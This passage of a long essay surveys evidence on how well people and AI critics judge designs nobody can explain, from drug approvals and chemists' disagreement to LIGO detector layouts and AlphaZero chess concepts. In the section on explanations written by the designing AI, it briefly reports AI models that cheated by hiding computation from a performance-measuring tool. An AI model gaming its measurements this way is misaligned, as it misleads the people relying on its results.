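The Comet rule, however, came from an explanation. Investigators worked out why the test had misled the company, so they could identify other tests that would be misleading for the same reason. If nobody can explain why an opaque part failed, engineers may have to choose between withdrawing only that part and withdrawing everything the same program designed.

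Thalidomide, sold from 1957 as a sedative, caused severe limb defects in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. Regulators responded by requiring tests in pregnant animals, usually of two species because rabbits showed the damage much more readily than rats. Regulators knew when the harm occurred and which animals would show it, and that was enough for a useful rule. Researchers did not identify the protein that thalidomide acts on until 2010, about half a century later.

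Trials can also catch harms that nobody predicted, because doctors record whatever happens to the patients. The main outcome of the rentosertib trial, for example, covered adverse events of every kind. A code check can't do this, because it covers only the limit states specified in the code. The closest equivalent to a trial for a floating platform would be an instrumented prototype at sea.

Small trials miss rare harms, though. In the rentosertib trial, 54 patients took the drug. By the rule of thumb $3/n$, a side effect that none of them had could still affect up to about 5.6% of patients. This is why regulators keep collecting reports after approval, and why some side effects are found only once the public is taking a drug.

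### Records that reviewers already have

Classification societies keep records of the questions their experts ask and the design changes that follow. A study of a few hundred approvals could count how many changes came from failed code calculations and how many from questions about the reasons for a design. If questions about reasons rarely led to important changes, a society could rely on calculations to approve a platform whose design nobody can explain, with little added risk. If those questions exposed many of the serious faults, approval depends on explanations much more than the written rules suggest. The count would have to separate familiar types of platform from new ones, because the experts' questions may be most useful for the new ones.

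For medicines, researchers could start with the 49 drugs whose mechanisms are unclear. They could match each one with drugs of known mechanism that were approved for the same disease at about the same time, then count withdrawals and serious new warnings in the ten years after approval. Withdrawals alone would be too rare to compare in such a small group, and even with warnings included, the researchers would probably need to add drugs from earlier decades. If the drugs with unclear mechanisms did no worse, regulators would have good reason to keep approving such drugs on trials alone. The comparison would not show whether knowing a drug's mechanism had helped people choose better tests, because drugs stopped by those tests would never have been approved.

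## How well people judge designs they did not make

The experts who reviewed the floating platform asked its designers for reasons, presumably because they expected to recognize a bad one. The better engineers are at finding faults in designs they understand, the more they lose when nobody can explain a design.

Measuring how well a reviewer judges designs requires two numbers: the share of faulty designs they catch and the share of sound designs they wrongly reject. The second is needed because a reviewer who rejects every design catches all the faulty ones without distinguishing them from sound ones. When nobody knows which designs are sound, researchers can still check whether reviewers agree, though this is a weaker test.

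### Chemists choosing molecules

Drug companies have run the weaker test, of whether reviewers are consistent, for more than twenty years. *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004) describes a review at Pharmacia in 2002, when the company was adding to its stock of compounds. Thirteen medicinal chemists, who select and modify molecules that might become drugs, went through about 22,000 candidates and rejected any they disliked. The company had split the candidates into 11 lists and hidden the same 250 compounds in each, all of which a very experienced chemist had already rejected. Most of the reviewers worked through two lists, and they were "not very consistent" in what they rejected.

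At Novartis, 19 chemists sorted about 4,000 fragments, small molecules that serve as starting points for drugs. The share each chemist accepted ranged from 7% to 97%, according to the magazine Chemistry World. The researchers defined consensus as agreement among at least three quarters of the chemists, and found it for only 8% of the fragments, nearly all of them rejections.

Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, fitted statistical models to each chemist's choices of compounds and found that one or two properties, such as size or the arrangement of rings, usually predicted them. The chemists believed they were weighing more properties, and often did not mention the ones that mattered most. If asked why they had rejected a compound, they would often have given a sincere but partly wrong answer.

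Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, made the task easier by showing Novartis chemists two molecules at a time and asking them to pick one. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often people agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Between chemists it was 0.40 in one trial round and 0.32 in another. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.40 means that two chemists pick the same molecule in 70 of every 100 pairs. When the same pair came up again, individual chemists repeated their earlier choice between 79% and 100% of the time.

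Disagreement limits how accurate the chemists can be. If one molecule in each pair really is the better choice, then one of two chemists must be wrong whenever they differ. Two chemists who differ on 30 of 100 pairs therefore make at least 30 mistakes in 200 judgements, so their average accuracy is at most 85%. It could be far lower, because they can also agree on the wrong molecule. Still, a model that Choung and colleagues trained on more than 5,000 of these choices predicted new ones fairly well, so the chemists do share some preferences.

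More recent work finds the same weak agreement. *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026) reports how well experts agreed when they rated individual steps in recipes for making complicated molecules. On a scale like kappa's, their agreement was 0.23 on whether a step was feasible and 0.13 on whether it was elegant. Differences in taste could explain the disagreement about elegance, but not about whether a reaction works.

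Chemists may not notice that a machine proposed a molecule. In *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), four chemists each saw 12 pairs of compounds, with one compound from an AI agent and a similar one from existing data, and tried to say which was which. They did no better than chance. With only 48 judgements, the test could have missed a modest ability to tell them apart, but it found little sign that AI-designed molecules look unusual to reviewers.

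None of these studies could establish who was right, because nobody develops the molecules that chemists reject. Drugs that succeeded despite looking strange to chemists give a hint. Lowe (2015), a medicinal chemist who writes about the industry, admits that chemists often "fear by default" whatever they don't recognize, and thinks this eliminates too many useful compounds. Lowe's best example is metformin, a diabetes drug with an unclear mechanism and a strange-looking structure, from a class that few chemists have explored.

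### Engineers judging shapes

Engineering parts are easier to study because a simulation can supply the right answer. In *When Crowdsourcing Fails*, Burnap, Ren and colleagues (2015) asked 181 people recruited online to rate the strength of eight brackets from 1 to 5. The brackets were all made from the same amount of material, and a program had calculated how far each would bend under the same load.

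The researchers hoped to identify experts without testing anyone. They expected experts to give similar ratings and everyone else to guess at random. Five clusters of people did give similar ratings, but only one was fairly accurate. The other four were consistently wrong, the worst by about two and a half points on the five-point scale, so agreement within a review panel does not show that its members are right. The statistical method that gave extra weight to consistent raters did worse than a plain average because it favored these clusters too.

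People trained in engineering judge designs more accurately. In *Wisdom of Micro-Crowds in Evaluating Solutions to Esoteric Engineering Problems*, Gecer Ulu, Messersmith and colleagues gave the same brackets to 15 graduate students in mechanical engineering. The students' average ratings were off by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 for the public. On three questions about 3D printing, the students' error was less than half the public's. Combining the students' bracket ratings with a statistical model cut the error to 0.17, lower than that of 93% of the individual students. This was still a sizable error, because the brackets were eight simple shapes that a computer can rank exactly.

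AI-generated designs can also be hard to judge because they look unfamiliar. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked 29 drone hobbyists and 127 students, most of them in an engineering design course, to pick the best drone for a task such as monitoring wildfires. Participants chose from 2, 8 or 16 AI-generated drones and saw pictures, performance figures, or both. People who saw only the figures chose best, and adding pictures made choices worse. Participants preferred the best-performing drones as long as these looked conventional and symmetrical.

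This result fits the view that measured performance is enough, though the experiment somewhat favored that view. Xu and colleagues defined the best drone by its simulated performance, so the performance figures nearly contained the answer. A picture is useful mainly when it shows something the simulator leaves out, such as a battery that nobody could reach to replace, but a drone with that flaw would still have counted as the best if it performed best in simulation.

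A conventional appearance can also be some evidence that a design is good. *MAGE* (2026), which describes an AI system for placing macros on chips, scores layouts on how much they resemble a human designer's, with tidy outlines and few notches. Layouts with higher scores tended to have better timing after routing, with a correlation of 0.38. The score accounts for about 14% of the variation in timing, and the result is borderline by the usual statistical standard. A reviewer who judged timing by appearance would probably do a little better than chance and much worse than a timing tool.

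Experts agree much more when they have good evidence. For *SimuVerity* (2026), two experts separately rated 30 computer-generated models of engineering systems, built in the simulation program Simulink. They had the specification and the simulation outputs as well as the model, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.87. Some of this agreement may have been easy to reach, since an automatic evaluator had given 12 of the 30 models a score of zero. Even so, the result suggests that the chemists disagreed partly because they had to judge by appearance.

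People also make mistakes in the inputs to an optimizer. In *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create* (2023), engineers used generative design software to make an engine bracket, a kind of part familiar to all of them. Only one produced a bracket that met the requirements and that the engineer was satisfied with, and many specified the loads wrongly. AI systems now do some of this setup, as in the floating platform project, but reviewers still have good reason to check the load cases before the shape.

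### How many faults people find in ordinary work

Reviewers of opaque designs should be compared with reviewers of ordinary ones, and people reviewing ordinary work miss many errors. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent about 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* test papers that each contained nine major planted errors. On the first paper, the reviewers found fewer than three of the nine on average, and training made little difference.

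Software inspectors do about as well. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), four people looked for usability defects in a piece of software. Each found between 22% and 47% of the defects, 34% on average, and few of their reports were false alarms. The person who spent the longest, nearly three hours, did not find the most.

The percentages overstate how well the inspectors did, because the total includes only defects that at least one of them found. Together they made 99 correct reports covering 72 different defects. If every defect had been equally easy to find and the inspectors had worked independently, that much overlap would imply a total of about 120 defects, of which each inspector would have found only about 21% on average.

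People can do much better than this under the right conditions. In *InstructMesh* (2026), 12 university students and others with no 3D modelling experience found 90.4% of the flaws in five AI-generated objects that had to be 3D-printable. They had the most trouble with faults in how the surface joined up, and the least with missing openings and stray material.

These participants knew that every object was flawed and roughly what it was for. A typical flaw was a mug with a sealed lid, which anyone who has used a mug can recognize as a problem. Nobody has similar experience with 169 metal squares in a microwave filter. The researchers had also found and marked the flaws themselves, so the 90.4% excludes any they missed.

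The same caution applies to stories of experts catching an AI's mistakes. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026) describes a physicist and an AI system working together on a detector for a proposed particle collider. The physicist caught a calculation that was wrong by a factor of two, a circular argument about how to monitor one instrument, and several mismatched technologies. The paper presents this as evidence that human review is essential. It is good evidence that review found serious errors, but nobody counted the errors the physicist missed.

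### What ten engineers said about unexplained output

Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, interviewed ten people who write and manage requirements in industries such as aerospace, cars and medical devices. Seven used AI tools that turn written requirements into diagrams of software and systems, and three had stopped using them. Nine of the ten named unexplained output as a problem, and people in every industry said they had to check the diagrams extensively by hand. A telecoms engineer said checking had stretched a two-week design phase to nearly six weeks. Another, in industrial automation, said checking took longer than drawing the diagrams would have.

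One participant, who works in energy, said their team did not show AI output to outside stakeholders at all "because we can't explain them properly." This is only one team, but its experience suggests a problem that error rates don't measure. A reviewer may be satisfied with a diagram but unable to tell an auditor why it looks as it does.

Interviews like these are good at revealing problems that an outsider would not have thought to ask about, but they can't show how common those problems are. Shah and colleagues recruited their participants through LinkedIn, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. Even if the ten had been a random sample, nine out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 55% to nearly 100%.

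The interviews also don't separate unexplained output from wrong output. In many of the examples, the tool had left out something the requirements plainly stated, such as a pause, a timeout or a link between the brakes and the central controller. Engineers would have had to check such a tool's work whether or not it gave reasons. They also understood what the diagrams meant, which nobody can do with an evolved circuit, even though they didn't know why the tool had drawn them that way.

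One workaround needed no explanation from the tool. Some engineers matched each requirement to a part of the diagram, which exposed the requirements that had no match. This is slow, but it catches omissions, which are easy to miss when reading a finished diagram.

### Reviewers who have help from AI

Some people hope that AI critics will improve human review, and earlier experiments tested whether AI systems could do this. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that people checking summaries spotted about 50% more flaws when a language model suggested possible ones. Explanations had done less well. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reported that people who saw an AI's reasons became more likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

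McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested AI critics on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist, so they helped mainly by filtering out false alarms.

Judging designs may still be the most useful thing for people to do. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 AI models 114 pairs of short modules of chip code, one correct and one faulty, and asked them to judge each module without running it. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the 12 models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

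False rejections matter because most code that reaches a reviewer is probably correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 modules have a bug. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed 3.5% of bugs and rejected 28.9% of correct modules. At those rates it would flag 48 faulty modules and about 275 correct ones, so only one flag in seven would point to a real bug. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 missed the same share of bugs but rejected only 1.8% of correct modules, so about three in four of its flags would be real. Engineers would soon stop reading GPT-5.4's flags but could rely heavily on Claude Haiku 5.5's.

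Mahmud also checked whether the models had flagged the faulty modules for the right reason. The explanation named the real defect in 94% of cases. Weaker models did worse. Meta's Llama 3.3 called 74% of the faulty modules buggy but explained the fault correctly in only 41%. Several weaker models improved a lot when they had to write their reasons before the verdict, since they rarely changed a verdict they had already given.

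Mahmud also found that AI models missed real bugs more often than artificial ones, which complicates testing an AI critic by planting known faults in a design. For 42 of the chip designs, Mahmud tested the models on both a real bug, written by an AI code generator, and an artificial one that changed a single operation. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases and the artificial one in 9 of 504. A critic that finds 18 of 20 planted faults would therefore probably find a smaller share of the real ones.

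For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted a piece of information. The best system caught a larger share of errors than the *BMJ* reviewers, who caught three out of nine, but the papers and errors were different. Litvak also did not count false alarms, so a system that complained about every paragraph could have scored well.

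Someone still has to check what the AI reports, and experts are only moderately good at that. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with each rating. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. They rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, which limited both the harm from its wrong ratings and the benefit from its correct ones.

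AI systems may also be more lenient than experts while agreeing with one another. In *Beyond SMILES* (2026), an expert and an Anthropic model graded the same 80 answers to drug-discovery questions. They disagreed on 57, and the model gave the higher grade on 46 of those. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.22. When a second Anthropic model regraded 40 of the answers, its kappa with the first model was 0.78. A company that used one model to check the other's grades would learn little from their frequent agreement.

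People adjust how much they use an AI when they see it make mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people use an AI system to draw diagrams and made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. Errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This is reassuring for work in which errors are visible at once, but a reviewer who approves a bracket whose design nobody can explain may not learn of a mistake for years, if ever, and so may have no errors to adjust to.

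### A direct test with opaque hardware

None of these studies measures how well engineers find faults in hardware that nobody can explain. The closest evidence is about familiar brackets, drones, everyday objects and short pieces of code. An experiment could test engineers on unexplained hardware fairly cheaply, since the designs already exist.

The organizers would collect conventional radio parts or brackets, along with optimized ones that their makers can't explain. Half of each kind would be sound. The rest would have passed their specified tests and then failed under some other condition, such as heat or slight manufacturing errors. The organizers would use real failures because planted faults are too easy to find. Practising engineers would get the drawings, specification and test results for each design, then approve or reject it, give a reason, and say how well they thought they understood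 it. Some would also get reports from an AI critic.

A study needs roughly 170 verdicts on faulty designs of each kind to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 35%. That would take at least about 35 engineers, each judging five faulty designs of each kind. More engineers would be better, because one engineer's verdicts tend to resemble one another.

If the engineers caught half the faults in conventional parts and hardly any in opaque ones, while rejecting about as many sound parts of each kind, reviewers would be losing a valuable ability to find faults when designs are opaque. If they caught a fifth of the faults in both, the reviewers' understanding had not been giving much protection, and companies should spend the money on more testing. The engineers' ratings of how well they understood each design could be the most useful result. If they caught more faults in the designs they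 felt they understood, a reviewer's complaint that a design makes no sense would be a good reason to hold it back. Otherwise, the complaint would reflect the reviewer's habits more than the design.

The result might not last. Lee and colleagues worry that engineers will lose the judgement that comes from making design decisions themselves, so the experiment would be worth repeating every few years with newly trained engineers.

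## Whether understanding can be recovered after the design exists

Engineers may eventually explain a design they do not understand today. If they usually do, reviewers mainly need to know how long the explanation will take. But some designs are never explained. In 1999, two years after Thompson described the evolved circuit, nobody knew how the chip recorded the length of a pulse.

Researchers have tried to recover understanding by analysing finished designs, by restricting the search so that people can read its results, and by teaching people what a program has learned.

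### Detectors that took months to explain

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes. In each of its two detectors, laser light bounces along two perpendicular, four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which alters how the light from the two arms combines.

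*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program called Urania that searches for better detector layouts. It works on a grid of cells. Most cells contain a beam splitter, a partly transparent mirror that divides the light, with an ordinary mirror on each of the four sides. A 3-by-3 grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, such as the transparency of each mirror and the distances between parts. A completely transparent mirror has no effect, so the program can produce very different layouts just by changing these numbers. The grid can represent the layout of Voyager, a planned LIGO upgrade.

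The physicists ran the search for four kinds of signal, including supernovae and the aftermath of collisions between neutron stars. To keep the comparison fair, they also let an optimizer tune more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each kind of signal. More than 50 of the new layouts still beat the tuned Voyager. At the most favourable frequency, the best layout for each signal was between 2.2 and 5.3 times as sensitive.

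The average gain for the neutron-star signals was 4.1. A detector with that gain can detect the same event 4.1 times as far away, so it covers about $4.1^3 \approx 69$ times the volume of space and should record about 69 times as many events. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Adhikari's research group, gives a lower figure of about 50. Both figures come from simulations.

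The detector layouts were hard to understand at first. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari recalls that they had "no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything." To simplify them, the physicists had a program set each mirror and beam splitter to its maximum or minimum transparency. If the detector's sensitivity barely changed, the program kept the new setting, which in effect removed the part. This usually got rid of most of the lasers. The physicists then replaced sections that carried almost no signal with a single laser that gave the same light, shortened some of the long paths, and optimized what was left.

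The physicists worked out what the remaining parts did by changing the simulation. For example, light pushes very slightly on any mirror it hits, and they could switch this effect off by giving every mirror infinite mass. Comparing the supernova layout with and without the effect showed that the push on some 10-gram mirrors makes the signal about 1,000 times stronger and adds only a little noise. Physicists already knew a simpler form of this effect, called an optical spring.

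Most of the layouts the physicists examined feed each arm from its own laser, whereas LIGO splits one beam at the corner. They expected from their analysis that the new arrangement would respond to a passing wave just as LIGO's does. They tested this by putting Voyager's arrangement into one of the new layouts, and the response stayed the same. The physicist Ronald Drever had proposed something similar in the 1980s.

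Krenn and colleagues explain three layouts in detail. According to Quanta Magazine, it took months to understand one design, which sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the sensor. Adhikari's team realized that the ring probably reduced quantum noise using a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Micah Hanks wrote in The Debrief in 2025 that many of the tricks in the other designs were still baffling.

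The known explanations all rely on ideas that physicists had already published. A layout that depends on an effect nobody has described could take much longer to explain, so the time it took to explain these three may be a poor guide to the rest.

The analysis also exposed a fault that the search had not accounted for. The simplified layouts had short cavities, pairs of mirrors that light builds up between, and heat in the mirror coatings would have caused unacceptable noise in some of them. The physicists raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimized again. They could have calculated this noise without understanding the layouts, but knowing which cavities mattered probably made it easier to see what to change.

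Krenn's group had a similar experience with a much smaller experiment. Sören Arlt, then Krenn's student, used a program to look for a way to entangle two photons that have never met, which means linking them so that measuring one reveals something about the other. The result looked nothing like the standard setup from 1993, and Krenn "was convinced that it must be wrong." The group analysed the design mathematically and confirmed that it should work, and a team in China built it successfully in 2024. The explanation came before the experiment, when a reviewer would need it.

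### Searches that return something readable

People can also make a search produce readable results from the start. The simplest way is to allow only standard parts and as few of them as possible. *When AI meets quantum information* (2026), a review of AI in quantum technology, describes a program called Klaus that does this for experiments with light. Klaus turns part of the design problem into a list of logical conditions and finds the smallest set of parts that satisfies them. If no smaller set works, every part is needed, which avoids one of the main difficulties with the microwave filter.

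In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) have a language model write a short program that generates a whole family of designs, an approach they call *meta-design*. They compare it to a program that draws a polygon by repeatedly moving forward and turning left by 360 degrees divided by the number of sides. Anyone who reads that program can see why it works for any number of sides.

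The researchers' designs are experiments that put several photons into a particular joint quantum state. It is much easier to calculate the state an experiment produces than to find an experiment that produces a given state. So they generated 56 million random programs, used each one to produce experiments of three sizes, and trained the model to recover the program from the three resulting states. They then gave the model the first three states, with four, six and eight photons, from each of 20 families that interest physicists.

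The model found correct programs for six of the 20 families. Physicists already knew general solutions for four of these, but the other two were new. The programs are short loops that add the same group of parts each time the experiment grows, so a reader can see the pattern.

For another six families, the programs produced the right states for the three sizes in the input and wrong ones for larger sizes. Three examples don't determine how a pattern continues. In one family that the model solved, the first three states contain 5, 8 and 13 combinations of photons. The next number could be 21, if each is the sum of the two before it, or 20, if the steps are 3, 5 and 7. The right answer is 21, but a program that gave 20 would be just as readable. One of the wrong programs also included light sources that contributed nothing to the result.

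Reviewers could catch these errors by running each program for larger sizes, as the researchers did. Every program that was right for the fourth size was also right for the fifth. Simulating larger sizes eventually takes too much computation, so a reviewer would still need to read the code to be confident about the hundredth size.

The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics*, a 2026 press release about the published version, suggests that the method could also work in materials science and engineering. The method should suit parts that come in many sizes, such as a series of filters for different frequencies. It would help less with a one-off aircraft bracket, because there is no family of related designs for the program to describe.

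### What readability costs

The detector for neutron-star signals gives the clearest measurement of how much performance is lost by simplifying a layout. The physicists made this trade deliberately, and the detector's sensitivity fell by half. If the loss is even across the frequency band, the gain over the tuned Voyager falls from a factor of 4.1 to about 2, and the gain in the volume of space covered falls from a factor of about 69 to about 9. Adhikari's group writes that the hand-simplified layouts keep most of the improvement, but for this one that is true only by a very generous measure.

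The explanation also covers only the parts kept in the simplified layout, which is half as sensitive as the original. Physicists can say much less about the removed parts, which provided the rest of the sensitivity. If a laboratory built the original because the simplified layout made sense, its reviewers would be relying on an explanation that leaves those parts out.

In other cases readability has little or no drawback. The simple light-scattering structures that Lalanne and Miller describe outperformed the optimized ones once the designers had added a thin film. Meta-design saves computing time where it works, because an ordinary search needs far more computation with each added photon. However, meta-design found no correct general program for 14 of the 20 families, although some of them may not have one.

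These examples suggest that people can simplify a design with little loss of performance if a few parts provide most of its performance. If hundreds of parts each add a little, any version simple enough to explain will perform much worse. Designers can find out which case they are in by removing parts one at a time, as Krenn and colleagues did, and measuring how performance changes.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

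People who cannot simplify a design may still be able to learn how such designs work by studying many examples. The best test of this comes from chess, where Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to some of the world's best players.

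AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguish AlphaZero's preferred line of play from a worse one, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose a different move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on the others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because the concepts did not seem new compared with human games, which would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

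Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The scores come from the published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
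|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without that advance, White would be losing. On puzzles testing this concept, the grandmaster improved from none of four to two of four.

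The evidence is encouraging but thin. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If the lessons had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would rise about 5% of the time. The study also lacked a comparison group trained on unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

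The board game Go provides broader evidence. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI behaviour, reports that human players have improved, partly by abandoning traditional strategies, since DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo beat the best of them.

Engineers could copy the method of the chess experiment. They would look at a pixelated metal pattern, guess which frequencies it lets through, check the guess against a simulation, and later be tested on new patterns. But the chess experiment rewarded players for agreeing with AlphaZero, while reviewers have to notice when the optimizer is wrong. Training engineers only on good designs might make them more inclined to approve bad ones, so the lessons would have to include failed designs.

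The grandmasters also learned without a verbal explanation. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in the bishop puzzle only loosely and say their account may not capture it fully. A player can use an idea that nobody can put into words, but a reviewer usually has to justify a decision to other people. Since most candidate concepts could not be taught even to another version of AlphaZero, engineers will probably learn only a small part of what an optimizer exploits.

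### Explanations written by the designing AI

AI agents can write down their reasons as they design, so it may seem unnecessary to recover those reasons afterward. In *AutoEnergyDesign* (Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models designed a building's energy system. They chose among eight technologies and set their sizes to minimize the total cost over 25 years. Before each change, the model had to write down what it was about to do and why. A script then ran the simulation, recorded the result, and restored the previous design if the change had not helped.

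The written reasons did not make the results worse. The agents' final design cost 0.23% less than the best design from a conventional evolutionary search. The agents came within 1% of their final cost after a median of 18 to 27.5 simulations, depending on the model, while the conventional search needed 192.

But the reasons a model gives can be wrong. Buonanno and colleagues therefore keep the scripts' output files, which are reliable, separate from the model's notes, which may not be, so that people can compare each reason with the recorded outcome. They also mention an earlier system in which AI models rewrote programs for graphics chips and often cheated, for instance by hiding computation from the tool that measured it. Reviewers who read only a model's own account could easily miss such cheating.

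A design change can improve the result even when the reason given for it is wrong. Suppose an agent doubles the size of a battery and writes that this will cut the electricity bill. The total cost falls, so the script keeps the change. But the cost breakdown shows that the electricity bill hardly moved and the gas bill fell, because the battery let a heat pump run on stored solar power. An engineer who believed the agent's explanation might put the same battery in a building without a heat pump.

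People can also overrate explanations that read well. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people learned a strategy for testing electrical circuits and then had to apply it to two related kinds of problem. Some learned on their own, some received explanations written by an AI system, and others received short explanations written by experts. The AI-written explanations got higher quality ratings but did not help. The expert-written ones helped the people who had done better at the start.

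A reviewer should treat an AI's explanation as a set of predictions to test. If the AI says that a certain mirror amplifies the signal, the reviewer can make the mirror heavier in the simulation and see whether the signal weakens. Krenn and colleagues checked their own explanations this way, and the method works equally well whoever wrote the explanation. Testing an explanation takes much less time than finding one, so an AI that is right only half the time could still save people months.

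### Whether the gap is growing

Programs currently produce designs much faster than people explain them. Krenn and colleagues used about 1.5 million processor-hours to produce more than 50 layouts. With 1,000 processors, that would take about two months, or nearly one layout a day, while a single explanation took months. Adhikari's group estimates that people explored about ten fundamentally different layouts in 60 years, and that Urania explored thousands in weeks.

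Generating designs is also getting faster. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) train surrogate models that greatly reduce the need for the slow simulator, and the benefit grows with detector size.

It is harder to tell whether explaining the designs is getting faster. A program already does part of the simplifying, and physicists who have explained three layouts should need less time for the next one, because most of the layouts share the same arrangement of lasers. Meta-design can explain a whole family of designs at once. AI systems may eventually do the rest. *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents* (2025) describes agents that, as of late 2025, could propose and design quantum experiments but could not interpret their own results the way physicists do. Models have improved a great deal since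 then.

The best designs may also be the hardest to explain. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays chess at grandmaster level (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*). They could detect these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones, which contribute most to its strength. This result comes from one chess network and may not apply to physical designs such as brackets. But if stronger optimizers generally rely more on ideas that people lack, each generation of designs will take longer to explain.

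Together, these projects are good evidence that the gap is large, but they provide only weak evidence about whether it is widening, because none of them timed both activities over several years.

How much the gap matters also depends on how long reviewers can wait. Construction of LIGO began in 1994 and it detected its first gravitational wave in 2015, so a few months of analysis would hardly have delayed it. A company that can generate a radio chip layout in six minutes will not wait months to approve it, and may have replaced the layout before anyone can explain it. An explanation that comes that late is no more useful for approving the chip than no explanation, although it could still improve later chips.

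### Timing explanations of the unexplained detectors

The detector layouts are public, and physicists have explained only a few of them in detail, so they would be well suited to measuring how long it takes people to understand a design after it exists. Organizers could give teams of physicists 100 hours per layout and give half of the teams AI help. Each team would predict how removing a certain mirror or doubling its mass changes the sensitivity, and the organizers would check the predictions with the simulator. Predictions are a better test than asking the teams whether they understand the layout, because people can be satisfied with a wrong explanation.

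The organizers would repeat this every two years with layouts from the newest programs. If the teams kept explaining about the same share of the layouts in 100 hours, reviewers could schedule approvals around a delay of known length. If the share fell steadily even with AI help, waiting would not solve the problem, and reviewers would more often have to choose between a version they can understand and one they can only test.

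Engineers could measure how much worse readable versions perform by running each search twice with equal computing time and limiting the number of parts in one run. They should do this for brackets and radio parts as well as detectors, because a company will accept a readable bracket far more readily if the extra weight is 2% than if it is 100%.
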